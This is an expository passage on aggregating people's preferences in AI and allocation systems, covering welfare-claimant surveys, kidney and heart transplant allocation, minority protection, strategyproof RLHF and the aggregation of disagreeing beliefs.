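Asking non-claimants to put themselves in a claimant's place may not give an agency answers closer to the claimants' own. In the US study, non-claimants gave ratings 5.9 points above the claimants' ratings when answering for themselves, and 6.4 points above when imagining being claimants. When claimants took the non-claimants' perspective, their ratings moved only 1.1 points towards the non-claimants' ratings.

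Claimants rated decisions about their own application, and non-claimants rated decisions about a stranger's. Swapping these perspectives hardly changed either group's answers, which also helps to rule out the simpler explanation that the gap arose just because people are more careful for themselves.

The asymmetry is clearer in the UK study, where people had a financial reason to predict well. Claimants' predictions closed 4.8 points of the 5.7-point gap, while non-claimants' predictions closed only 1.5. Non-claimants who had previously claimed other benefits, knew current claimants or expected to claim soon were not detectably better at predicting.

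Dong and colleagues registered three predictions before the UK study, and only one was confirmed, that non-claimants would guess poorly. They had expected people to value a one-week gain in speed less than 5 points of accuracy, but people valued the two about equally. They had also expected to find distinct subgroups with different patterns of trade-offs, but found no clear set of subgroups.

### The third study fits the headline less well

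In December 2024, Dong and colleagues asked 800 Americans, half of them claimants, to choose between pairs of AI programs. In the scenario, public servants took 40 working days to process a claim and wrongly rejected 30% of claims. Each program was up to 50% faster than the public servants and made up to 50% more errors, where 10% more errors meant wrongly rejecting 33% of claims.

Claimants cared less about speed than non-claimants did. Making a program 50% faster raised its chance of being chosen by 11 percentage points among claimants and 19 among non-claimants. This is surprising, because claimants are the ones who have to wait.

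However, claimants were not more worried about errors than non-claimants. Raising wrongful rejections by 50% lowered a program's chance of being chosen by 64 percentage points among non-claimants and 58 among claimants. Non-claimants also reacted slightly more strongly to increases of 30% and 40%, and the groups barely differed on smaller increases. Since both options were AI programs, this study could not show whether claimants disliked AI itself.

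The prediction errors were also more evenly balanced between the two groups. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about speed by 8.2 points and about accuracy by 4.9. Claimants predicted non-claimants' interest in speed fairly well but underestimated their interest in accuracy by 8.0 points. Together, the studies support the claim that the two groups differ, but the claim that only claimants understand the other group rests mainly on the UK study.

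The average trade-off also varied with the study design. In the third study, people accepted about 0.2% more wrongful rejections for each 1% of waiting time saved. A week is 12.5% of a 40-working-day wait, so they would accept about 2.5% more wrongful rejections to save one. If the starting rate is 30%, that is an increase of only 0.75 percentage points, compared with 2.4 and 5 in the earlier studies. An agency shouldn't treat any of these figures as a fixed measure of what the public would accept, and it would still have to decide whose preferences to use.

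The ratings also don't show why claimants are warier. They might place more value on dealing with a person, or they might doubt that the AI would be as accurate as the survey stated. As with the two residents in the clinic's poll, the same answer can reflect either a goal or a belief.

### From one set of priorities to many in kidney exchange

Earlier research on kidney exchange tried to model people's disagreements directly. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them swap donors with one another. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants. Several sets often tie, so the algorithm needs a way to decide which patients to favour.

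*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) builds on an earlier survey that Freedman and four colleagues ran on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The 289 respondents compared eight fictional patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem.

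The original team pooled all the answers and fitted one Bradley-Terry score to each patient, much as RLHF fits one reward. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and an otherwise identical heavy drinker scored 0.103. The model therefore predicts that 1 / (1 + 0.103) = 91% of choices between them would favour the first patient. A 30-year-old light drinker with cancer in remission scored 0.236 and a healthy 70-year-old light drinker scored 0.070, so the model predicts that 77% of choices would favour the younger patient and 23% the older. An algorithm that uses these scores still favours the younger patient every time it has to choose between the two.

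Freedman replaced the single set of scores with a distribution, using a model that economists developed to estimate demand for products such as cars:

score of a patient = w₁ × (aged 30) + w₂ × (rarely drinks) + w₃ × (no cancer) + random error

Each bracket is 1 if the description fits and 0 if it doesn't. The weights vary from person to person, and Freedman estimated their averages, their spread and how they vary together. Whenever a patient and donor entered the simulated exchange, the algorithm drew a new set of weights at random and used it to rank the possible recipients of that donor's kidney. These weights represented the views of a random member of the surveyed population, not the donor's.

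Freedman simulated five years of matching 50 times for each of three algorithms. All three matched about 62% of patients, because each had to find the largest possible number of transplants first. The algorithm that used one set of scores almost always matched the healthy young light drinkers and matched less popular patients less often. The algorithm that ignored the survey treated all eight patient types about equally, and Freedman's algorithm fell between the two.

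Freedman measured success by each recipient's rank, from 1 to 8, under the weights drawn for that donation. The median was 3.24 for her algorithm, 3.66 for the single set of scores and 4.06 for equal treatment. Only her algorithm used those weights to choose recipients, which makes this evidence weaker than it looks. The test shows that an exchange can reflect varied opinions without losing transplants, but not that patients would consider the result fairer. Random draws give unpopular patients a better chance, though a patient might reasonably object that her priority depended on whose opinion was drawn.

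Later work has questioned whether such surveys measure anything stable. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) used interviews with members of the public to examine whether people have well-defined moral preferences about who should get a kidney. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found a different problem with language models, which gave nearly the same answer every time to dilemmas on which people disagree.

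### Asking about results instead of patients

It may also be better to ask people about the results of a transplant system than to have them choose between two patients. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, argue that people should say what they want the system to achieve and leave an algorithm to work out which patients to prioritise. They had 26 people from academic communities compare pairs of results for the whole US heart transplant system. From each person's answers to about 40 questions, they estimated how much weight that person gave to each of six goals. They then averaged the weights across people and trained a policy to best meet the goals under those average weights.

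| Goal | Average weight (standard deviation) | Current rules | Most life years first | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 0.37 (0.17) | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 (0.20) | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 (0.09) | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 (0.08) | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
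| Transplant rate, patients who are biologically hard to match | 0.10 (0.16) | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 (0.04) | 610 | 745 | 731 |

People's priorities vary widely. For the priority given to patients who are hard to match, the standard deviation exceeds the average, so a few people must have cared about this goal far more than the rest. This disagreement hardly affects the choice between the current rules and the trained policy, because the trained policy does better on everything except distance. It matters more when the trained policy is compared with one that always picks the patient with the most life years to gain, which someone who cares only about life years would prefer. Someone who cares about disadvantaged patients would prefer the trained policy.

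These 26 people were not selected for having a stake in the system. *Should Adherence to Medical Recommendations Be a Requirement for Kidney Transplant Candidacy?* argues that when principles conflict, the people an allocation system affects are best placed to decide which goals come first. In kidney allocation, those people are mainly patients and their families.

Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* that patients have a reason to exaggerate the importance of whatever would move them up the list. They also note that small rural hospitals gain from sharing organs over long distances, while urban hospitals lose. The answers of the most affected people may therefore reflect their interests as well as their values.

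The public has less to gain from an allocation than the people most affected by it, but can be harsh towards groups they don't expect to join. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports a survey on liver allocation in which 76.5% of respondents wanted to prioritise patients who a model predicted would drink less. Most seemed to be thinking of medical benefit, since 92.9% wanted to prioritise patients with better predicted survival and only 21.2% wanted to use predicted contributions to society.

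Self-interest seems less of a problem in the welfare studies. All claimants benefit from both speed and accuracy, so none could gain an advantage over the others by misstating how they would trade one for the other.

### When people disagree about the fairness rule itself

So far, the planner has chosen the welfare objective and people have only supplied their utilities. But people also have views about how equal the result should be. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, let them express these views as part of their preferences. They use a model from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which each person's score is:

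vᵢ = uᵢ − αᵢ × (average amount by which others are ahead of i) − γᵢ × (average amount by which i is ahead of others)

Here uᵢ is the person's ordinary utility, αᵢ measures how much they dislike being behind, and γᵢ how much they dislike being ahead. The average of how far others are ahead of i counts anyone behind i as zero, and vice versa. The planner maximises the sum of the scores.

Suppose Ana and Ben again share 100 hours of a tutor's time, but each hour is now worth 2 to Ana and 3 to Ben. Giving Ben every hour maximises total utility, at 300. Moving one hour to Ana lowers the total by 1 but narrows the gap between them by 5. If k is Ana's dislike of being behind plus Ben's dislike of being ahead, the move is worthwhile when 5k is greater than 1. When k is above 0.2, the planner therefore keeps moving hours until their utilities are equal at 120 each, with 60 hours for Ana and 40 for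 Ben.

| Ana's dislike of being behind | Ben's dislike of being ahead | k | Sum of scores if Ben gets everything | Sum of scores if they are equal | Hours for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 300 − 0.17 × 300 = 249 | 240 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 300 − 0.25 × 300 = 225 | 240 | 60 |

Total utility falls by a fifth in the second case. Shirali and colleagues prove that this loss grows at most in proportion to how strongly people dislike inequality, however many people there are. An individual can lose much more, and with n people, one person's utility can fall to almost 1/n of what it was. This typically happens when everyone wants the same things and that person had been getting nearly all of them.

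People could also misreport their views. In the first case, Ana would get 60 hours instead of none by claiming a dislike of 0.20. Shirali and colleagues note that a planner can remove the incentive to misreport by charging people for the effect their reports have on others, but a benefits agency can hardly charge its claimants.

### Should a dislike of inequality count like any other preference?

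The argument for counting people's concern for others is that the planner is supposed to serve people's own goals, and many people care how others fare. If a planner asks Ben how much he values a tutor but ignores his discomfort at leaving Ana with nothing, it replaces part of his goals with its own.

In the two-person model, the planner never destroys goods to please envious people as long as k is below 1, because taking an hour from Ben and giving it to nobody lowers total value by 3 and reduces the penalty for inequality by only 3k. Shirali and colleagues assume that each dislike is below 0.5, which keeps k below 1.

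A more serious objection is that Ana's share depends on temperament. Her need for a tutor is the same in both rows of the table, but she gets 60 hours if Ben feels bad about being ahead and none if he hardly minds. She would also get less time if she were less resentful. If Ana has a claim to some of the tutor's time, that claim shouldn't disappear because she and Ben are both relaxed about inequality.

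It is also hard to count people's dislike of inequality without counting less attractive preferences. Suppose one patient would gain 10 from a kidney and another would gain 9, but 1,000 strangers slightly prefer that the second patient get it because the first drinks. If that preference is worth 0.01 to each stranger, it adds 10 to the second patient's total, and the second patient gets the kidney by 19 to 10. A planner that counts the dislike of inequality but not the dislike of drinkers, on the grounds that the first is nobler, is relying on a moral standard of its own.

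A planner could avoid some of these problems by distinguishing distress about inequality from the judgement that it is wrong. If being behind humiliates Ana, that is a harm to her and belongs in her utility. Ben may think an equal division is right, but presumably not because it would please him, so his view is better treated as an argument or a vote about which objective the planner should use. Under max-min, for example, Ana would get her 60 hours however either of them felt about inequality.

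The same distinction applies to the welfare studies, where non-claimants rated how an agency should handle other people's applications. They have a legitimate say in the rules as taxpayers and possible future claimants. But giving their ratings the same weight as claimants' ratings lets people who aren't waiting for a decision determine how long claimants wait and how many are wrongly refused.

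## How can a planner protect minorities, and what does protection cost?

A planner can help the clinic's night workers in five main ways: choose a more inequality-averse objective, guarantee each group a minimum, give some people extra weight, run separate policies for separate groups, or favor each group in turn. The table applies these remedies to the original clinic. For plans that change from week to week, it shows long-run average utilities.

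| Remedy | What the clinic does | Each day worker (90) | Each night worker (10) | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (maximise the sum) | Plan A | 10 | 0 | 900 | – |
| Nash welfare | Plan B | 9 | 5 | 860 | 40 |
| Max-min | Plan C | 6 | 6 | 600 | 300 |
| Minimum of 2.5 for everyone | Plans A and B in alternate weeks | 9.5 | 2.5 | 880 | 20 |
| Minimum of 5 for everyone | Plan B | 9 | 5 | 860 | 40 |
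| Double weight for night workers | Plan B | 9 | 5 | 860 | 40 |
| Separate policies | Plan A for day workers, plan C for night workers | 10 | 6 | 960 | None, but the clinic lacks the staff |
| One patient drawn by lot each week decides | Plan A in 90% of weeks, plan C in 10% | 9.6 | 0.6 | 870 | 30 |
| Equal turns for the two groups | Plans A and C in alternate weeks | 8 | 3 | 750 | 150 |

Giving up more doesn't always protect a minority better. The weekly draw gives up 30 and provides each night worker with only 0.6, while alternating plans A and B gives up 20 and provides each with 2.5. Equal turns leave everybody worse off than using plan B every week.

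### The price of a guaranteed minimum

If the clinic can change its hours from week to week, the planner can guarantee night workers any average utility up to 6. Up to 5, mixing plans A and B reduces the clinic's total least, and each extra unit for every night worker lowers that total by 40 / 5 = 8. Above 5, the planner has to mix plans B and C, and each extra unit lowers the total by 260. A minimum of 5 therefore lowers the total by 40, and a minimum of 5.5 lowers it by 170.

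Guarantees are closely related to extra weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when a planner maximises the sum subject to a minimum for each person, its choice also maximises a weighted sum, in which the weight of person i is:

wᵢ + ηᵢ

Here wᵢ is the person's original weight and ηᵢ is an extra weight, which is zero for anyone above their minimum. In the clinic, dividing the cost of 8 per unit among ten night workers gives each an extra weight of 0.8 and a total weight of 1.8, the weight at which plans A and B tie. For minimums between 5 and 6, the extra weight is 26 and the total is 27, where plans B and C tie.

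The two remedies can lead to different choices when circumstances change. Suppose plan B starts to take 2 from each day worker instead of 1. A planner that gives night workers double weight goes back to plan A, because 900 is more than 90 × 8 + 2 × 50 = 820. A fixed weight limits how much other people can lose for each unit the minority gains. A planner with a minimum of 5 stays with plan B, and the loss rises from 40 to 130, because a fixed minimum limits how badly the minority can do but not how much others lose.

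Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested minimum welfare levels on their data about language models' answers. One natural minimum is the welfare each person would get if the model picked answers at random, which the planner can always guarantee by doing so. Average welfare fell as they raised the minimum, and most of the loss came from protecting a few people who would otherwise have fallen below it. A developer could avoid that loss by dropping these people from the data, but the minimum is meant to protect them.

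### Can one person decide for everyone?

Suppose plan B gave night workers a utility of 7, so that max-min selected it. Then a patient with a severe chronic illness joins the clinic. She gets a utility of 1 from plans A and B and 1.1 from plan C, so max-min now selects plan C. This raises her utility by 0.1 and lowers the other 100 patients' utility by a total of 280.

A defender of max-min can answer that the worst-off person has the strongest claim because everyone else is still doing much better than she is. That is a good answer when she has a lot to gain. But max-min would make the same choice if she gained only 0.001, or if it made a million people worse off.

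Nash welfare avoids this result, since her 10% gain can't make up for even one day worker losing a third of their utility. A guaranteed minimum of 1 also avoids it, because the planner can maximise the sum once everyone has reached that minimum. But if the minimum were 5, no plan would meet it, and the planner would need another rule for people it cannot bring up to that level.

A planner could also apply max-min to groups, as MaxMin-RLHF does. One patient then has little effect on her group's average, but someone has to define the groups.

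### Who draws the groups?

Suppose the clinic guarantees every group an average utility of at least 5. Plan A gives the night workers nothing, so it fails if the clinic groups patients by working hours. But if the clinic groups them by neighbourhood, and the ten night workers live in the same area as ten day workers, plan A passes because the area's average is exactly 5.

Grouping by working hours can also hide people who do badly. If plan B gave eight night workers 6 each and the other two only 1 each, perhaps because those two can't travel after dark, the group's average would still be 5.

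To protect minorities, a planner can use smaller groups or guarantee something to every individual. But the smaller the group, the less data the planner has about it, and the more easily one hard-to-satisfy person can determine the result. Combining a low minimum for individuals with a higher minimum for groups seems better than relying on either alone.

Separate policies avoid part of this problem when people don't have to share. A language model can be blunt with one user and cautious with another, and a clinic can send reminders in several languages. Opening hours are harder to separate, because the separate policies in the table would need plan A's day staff and plan C's night staff at the same time. If the planner split the existing staff in proportion to each group's size, the night workers would get a tenth of the hours, which might be too little for the clinic to open at night at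 all.

### Learning what each group wants

Most of these remedies require the planner to know how much each group values each option. Zhong and colleagues worked out how much data this takes in RLHF. In their method, multi-party RLHF, the developer records which party made each comparison, where a party can be a person or a group:

1. Fit a separate Bradley-Terry reward for each party, assuming that a few underlying factors, common to all parties, explain all the rewards.
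2. Calculate a margin of error around each party's reward.
3. Score each policy by the sum, product or minimum of the parties' rewards, using the least favourable rewards within those margins.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The caution in step 3 stops the planner from choosing a policy that only looks good because there is little data about it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times:

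C × √((r² + d × r² × log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons per party, M the number of parties, d the number of features that describe an output, and r the number of underlying factors. C measures how poorly the comparisons cover what the best policy would do. The bound is the same for all three objectives, so a planner can choose among them on ethical grounds rather than by which is easiest to learn.

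The formula divides by M because every party's answers help to identify the common factors. With 1,000 features, 3 factors, 1,000 parties and δ = 0.05, the quantity divided by n is about 81. It would be about 1,000 if the planner learned each party's reward separately. Learning them together therefore makes the possible error about 3.5 times smaller, ignoring constants.

Small groups are still a weak point. The guarantee applies only if each party supplies many more comparisons than there are features. If some parties supply more than others, the guarantee depends on the smallest number supplied, so one group that rarely gives feedback weakens it for everyone. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

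Zhong and colleagues also simulated 24 parties in three equally large clusters that wanted different things. The method's shortfall in Nash welfare shrank as the number of comparisons per party rose from 150 to 3,000. With a single pooled reward, the shortfall stayed large throughout, even when every party counted equally. Its size depends on how strongly the simulated parties disagreed, but the simulation confirms that more data alone doesn't fix pooling.

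The planner also can't learn where a party's zero is from comparisons, since these reveal only differences in reward. Zhong and colleagues add the same constant to every reward and acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different policy. Someone must also tell the planner who the parties are, how much each should count and which of their preferences are admissible.

### Whose preferences should a planner ask about next?

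Human feedback is expensive, so developers often let an AI guess some of the answers. It guesses some people's preferences less accurately than others', which raises the question of whom to spend the human feedback on. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, treat this as an allocation problem. A person's "utility" here is the accuracy of the training data about them, which is 1 minus the average squared error of the AI's guesses. A question that the person has answered counts as having no error. With a limited number of questions, the planner maximises:

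Σ wᵢ × (Uᵢ + ε)^ρ / ρ

Uᵢ is the person's utility, wᵢ their weight and ε a small constant. When ρ is 1, this is a weighted average. Lower values of ρ favour people whose preferences the data represent badly, as lower values of p do for the power means. Ding and colleagues prove that if ρ is low enough and there is only one max-min choice, the planner makes that choice whatever the weights are. A planner who lowers ρ that far therefore can't also protect a group by giving it extra weight.

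The first part of their theorem about group requirements is that maximising the average can miss a requirement that the planner could have met. Suppose the planner can ask either Ana or Ben one question, which raises that person's accuracy to 1. Without a question, the AI's guesses give an accuracy of 0.6 for Ana and 0.3 for Ben. The application requires 1 for Ana and 0.3 for Ben. Asking Ana meets both requirements, with an average of 0.65. Asking Ben gives 0.6 for Ana and 1 for Ben, with an average of 0.8, so a planner that maximises the average asks Ben. This helps the person with the less accurate data but misses Ana's requirement, because the average takes no account of requirements set for reasons other than helping the worst off.

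The second part is that suitable weights can fix this if the groups don't overlap and the planner has enough questions to meet every group's requirement. There are then weights, equal within each group, for which a choice that maximises the weighted average meets all the requirements. Asking Ana would raise her accuracy by 0.4 and asking Ben would raise his by 0.7, so Ana needs a weight more than 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75 times Ben's. In the general proof, the planner first meets each group's requirement with as few questions as possible, starting with the largest expected errors, and uses the rest on the largest errors that remain. The planner then chooses weights that rank all these questions at least as high as the rejected ones. Finding the weights this way would require knowing the AI's errors in advance.

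In the experiments, Ding and colleagues estimated those errors by comparing a small model's guesses with those of three other models. They used simulated users with synthetic preferences, and revealed the true answers to 20% of the questions. A random tenth of the users formed a priority group. These are the accuracies for one of the four main collections of users, multiplied by 100:

| How the planner chooses questions | Average user | Worst-represented 10% | Priority group |
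|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| New method, equal weights, ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| New method, double weight for the priority group, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Across the four collections, the last setting raised the priority group's accuracy by about 4 points and lowered the average by only 0.1 to 0.2. With double weight and ρ = 1, the priority group gained 9 to 10 points and received more than a third of the questions, which left badly represented users outside the group worse off.

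The priorities mattered much less once a model had been trained on the data. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues compared four settings, each measure of how well the model predicted users' preferences varied by at most 0.13 points across the settings. Choosing questions by the new method instead of at random improved the measures by at least 0.37 points. Asking better questions therefore helped, but the planner had little control over which users benefited.

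### Giving each group a turn

Under random dictatorship, the planner draws one person by lot and does what that person wants. Everyone has the same chance of deciding, which answers Diamond's complaint that some planners never give some people a chance. But the rule leaves out compromises. In the clinic, if the planner used plan B in 40% of weeks and plan A in the rest, day workers would still get 9.6, as they do under the weekly draw, and night workers would get 2 instead of 0.6.

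Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how much of the best achievable welfare random dictatorship lost in their four datasets. The loss was 15.7% in the kidney data, 26.0% for language models' answers, 31.0% for food donations and 41.8% in the trolley problems. It was larger where people disagreed more. The majority's side of a question had 83% support on average in the kidney data, compared with about 70% in the trolley problems.

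A fixed rotation gives each group the same average share as a lottery, without the risk of a long run of losses. If a lottery gives the night workers a 10% chance of deciding each week, they have a 12% chance of getting nothing in the next 20 weeks. Neither method suits somebody who needs treatment every week.

Turns make more sense when there is no good compromise. Halpern and colleagues mention the criticism that rules rewarding broad acceptability favour bland answers over distinctive ones. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) also offers some theoretical support for randomness. It studies algorithms that shortlist options, such as films, for people with different tastes. An algorithm can always maximise total utility without randomness, but in some cases only a randomised one leaves every type of user better off than choosing alone.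 Since each user picks their own film, the result is only loosely relevant to a clinic that everyone shares.

### Does protection reward dishonesty?

The main attraction of random dictatorship is that it is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by lying. If someone else is picked, your report makes no difference, and if you are picked, the planner does what you asked for.

The other remedies are easy to manipulate if the planner relies on what people report:

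- **The sum:** one night worker who reports a utility of 46 from plan B, instead of 5, raises its total to 901 and gets it chosen over plan A.
- **Max-min:** one day worker who reports 4 from plan C, instead of 6, makes the planner switch to plan B, which gives her 9.
- **Extra weight:** if night workers count double, 11 day workers who register as night workers can bring back plan A, by 1,010 to 1,009.
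- **A minimum for the group's average:** ten such false registrations lift the average under plan A to 5.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people can manipulate both MaxMin-RLHF and multi-party RLHF. In one example, two people each care about a different feature. The first output contains 1/2 of each feature, so each person's utility is 1/2. The second contains 3/4 of the first person's feature and none of the second person's. A planner that maximises the sum of utilities should pick the first output. But if the first person pretends to dislike the second person's feature, the reported total for the first output falls from 1 to 1/2, and the planner picks the second. The first person's utility rises to 3/4 and the second person's falls to 0. In the worst case, one dishonest person can reduce everyone's welfare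 to almost nothing when the planner maximises the sum.

Ensuring that nobody can gain by lying can also reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k people, any method with this property, called strategyproofness, delivers at most 1/k of the best achievable welfare in the worst case, or at most 1% for 100 patients. The losses of 16–42% that Wojtowicz and colleagues measured are a better guide to ordinary cases.

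In the model that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, random dictatorship is strategyproof, and so is putting each question to a vote, as long as extra support never counts against an option. Exaggerating doesn't help because a vote records which option a person prefers but not how strongly. For the same reason, ordinary pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof if people always choose the option they prefer. When their choices are noisier, everyone has an incentive to answer as if their preferences were stronger than they are.

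This makes it hard to protect minorities and discourage lying at the same time. The case for plan B depends on how much the night workers stand to gain, but these rules discourage lying by leaving that information out.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking the median of people's estimated weights for each feature. People gain little by exaggerating, because making an already extreme report more extreme doesn't change the median. The rule is approximately strategyproof if the planner can adjust each feature independently. It also approaches the best average result as the numbers of people and comparisons grow, provided the median is close to the mean. In the clinic, the median patient is a day worker, so the result doesn't depend on how badly the night workers need an appointment.

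Checking records is often better than asking people to report their needs. An employer's rota shows who works nights, and a medical record shows who needs dialysis. But these checks miss people whose needs are undocumented, such as night workers paid in cash.

### Needs, tastes and the wish to harm others

Suppose ten patients like to sleep late and report the same utilities as the night workers. Every formula in this section would treat the two groups identically. Most of us would still give the night workers priority, because they can't come during the day, while the late sleepers only prefer not to.

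The arguments for protection don't all apply equally to minorities with unusual needs and those with unusual tastes. If a training method has misjudged what a minority wants, the planner should correct the mistake in either case. The argument that a planner should help the people with the most to lose applies mainly to needs. It extends to tastes only if disappointment is really as bad for the late sleepers as their figures imply, and someone who has cultivated an expensive taste may have to bear part of its cost. The argument from repeated losses works well for tastes, since it seems unfair if the same people never get the hours, music or style of answer they like, but taking turns is often not enough to meet a need.

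None of these arguments supports a group that wants to harm others, but the formulas can still favour one. Suppose four patients get a utility of 2 from a clinic that also treats refugees and 7 from one that turns them away. Five refugees get 8 if the clinic treats them and 3 if it doesn't. Total utility is higher if the clinic treats the refugees (48 against 43). But a planner using max-min would turn them away, because the lowest utility is then 3 instead of 2. So would a planner maximizing Nash welfare, which is 583,443 if the refugees are turned away and 524,288 if they are treated. Objectives that favour the worst off can thus reward people for being unhappy when others benefit.

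A planner therefore has to screen preferences before it combines them, for instance by counting only how a plan affects each person's own treatment. This rule would still count the night workers' preference for plan B, even though plan B leaves the day workers worse off. The night workers would like plan B just as much if it left nobody worse off, whereas the four hostile patients want the refugees to be worse off.

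## Whose beliefs should the planner use when people disagree about the facts?

Patients who want the same things from a clinic can still prefer different plans, because they expect different results. Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that everyone, including the planner, uses the same probabilities.

### Why the planner can't follow everyone's beliefs

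Suppose Ana thinks there is a 60% chance that a delivery will arrive on time, and Ben thinks there is a 40% chance. Neither cares about the delivery itself. The planner can promise Ana a laptop if the delivery is on time, or promise her one if it is late. Ana prefers the first promise. Ben gets nothing either way, so he is indifferent, and under the Pareto principle the planner must also prefer the first promise. Let q be the planner's probability that the delivery is on time, and a the score it gives to Ana having a laptop. Then:

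q × a > (1 − q) × a, so q > ½

If the planner makes the same two promises to Ben instead, he prefers the one that pays when the delivery is late, and Ana is indifferent. With b as the score for Ben having a laptop:

(1 − q) × b > q × b, so q < ½

The planner would need to use Ana's beliefs when a choice affects only Ana and Ben's when it affects only Ben. A planner that ranks plans by their expected score cannot do this, because it has a single set of probabilities and no probability can be both above and below ½.

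Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published a general result of this kind in 1979. They considered a group that merges its members' probabilities into one set and, separately, their utilities into one scale, and then maximises expected utility. No such procedure can respect every unanimous preference unless it has a dictator. Philippe Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995 for people who obey Savage's axioms. Mongin (2005), in *Spurious unanimity and the Pareto principle*, sets out its premises:

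- Each person maximises expected utility, using her own utilities and her own probabilities.
- The planner also maximises expected utility, using some utilities and some probabilities.
- The planner obeys the Pareto principle.
- People's beliefs and goals differ enough. Roughly, their probabilities are not the same, and they rank some outcomes in opposite ways.

Whether a planner can satisfy all the premises depends on the version of the Pareto principle. The weak version applies only when everybody strictly prefers the same plan, and a planner can satisfy it along with the other premises only by adopting one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. The strong version also applies when some people are indifferent, as Ben was to Ana's laptop, and no planner can satisfy it along with the other premises.

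According to Mongin, most people who discuss the theorem would keep the requirement that the planner be rational and give up the Pareto principle. That may seem a large sacrifice, since it is hard to see what could be wrong with a plan that everyone prefers.

### A duel that both men want

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, answer with an example. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, and either can still back out. Each gives winning a utility of 1, no duel a utility of 0, and losing, which is fatal, a utility of −5. If a man puts his chance of winning at p, his expected utility from fighting is:

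p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−5) = 6p − 5

This is above 0 when p is above 5/6, or about 83%. If both men are that confident, both prefer to fight, and under the Pareto principle the planner must prefer the duel too. But their true chances of winning add up to 100%, so they can't both be right. At even odds, each man's expected utility is −2, and whoever wins, the two utilities add up to −4.

Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, meaning that people agree on a plan only because their differences in goals and in beliefs cancel out. His own example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to end it. The others treasure the old way of life and expect the bridge only to make things a little more convenient. All of them want the bridge, but Mongin thinks an international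 organisation shouldn't base its case for funding it on their agreement.

Such cases are easy to produce. Suppose one person prefers outcome A to outcome B and thinks some event will probably happen, while another prefers B to A and thinks it probably won't. Both will prefer a plan that delivers A if the event happens and B if it doesn't to the reverse plan. Mongin shows that, under Savage's axioms, there are infinitely many cases like this whenever people's beliefs differ at all and they rank at least one pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

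### Respecting agreement only when people share the probabilities

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep a narrower version of the Pareto principle. They call a plan a lottery if everyone agrees on the probability of each of its outcomes. Their restricted Pareto condition requires the planner to be indifferent between two lotteries if everyone else is. The condition doesn't apply to the duel, because the men disagree about who will win.

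They prove that a planner that maximises expected utility meets this condition if and only if both its probabilities and its utilities are weighted sums of people's own:

P₀(E) = v₁P₁(E) + … + vₙPₙ(E), with weights that add up to 1

u₀ = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ, apart from a constant

Here P₀(E) is the planner's probability for an event E, and u₀ is its utility. The second line is Harsanyi's result again, since everyone agrees on the probabilities in a lottery. The first line is more surprising, because a condition about events on which people agree determines what the planner must believe about events on which they don't. The proof of that line has three steps:

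1. If everyone gives an event a probability of ½, the planner must as well. Suppose it thought the event more likely. Take two outcomes, x and y, of which the planner prefers x. One plan gives x if the event happens and y if it doesn't, and another plan does the reverse. Everyone is indifferent between the plans, but the planner prefers the first, which breaks the condition.
2. If each person thinks that event E is exactly as likely as event F, the planner must think so too. Suppose it gave E 40% and F 30%. It would then give "not F" 70%. When events can be divided finely enough, there is a further event whose probability, for each person and for the planner, lies halfway between those of E and "not F". For each person this is ½, because the probabilities of F and "not F" add up to 1. For the planner it is (40% + 70%) / 2 = 55%, which contradicts step 1.
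3. The planner's probability for an event therefore depends only on the probabilities that people give it. Mixing events in other proportions shows that this dependence is linear, so it is a weighted sum. The weights add up to 1 because everyone is certain that something will happen.

If each duellist is 90% sure of winning, a planner who weights their beliefs equally puts the first man's chance of winning at (90% + 10%) / 2 = 50% and prefers no duel. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argue only that society can't use the men's agreement to justify the fight, not that anyone should stop them.

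They also worry about how governments might use the earlier theorems. If nobody can combine everyone's preferences, a president with a narrow majority may feel excused from trying to represent the rest of the country. They reply that the impossibility rests on a version of the Pareto principle that we have good reason to reject, so it doesn't justify ignoring minority views. But their own theorem doesn't require a planner to listen to anyone in particular, because it allows weights of zero. Further conditions are needed to guarantee everyone a positive weight.

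### Is an average a sensible belief?

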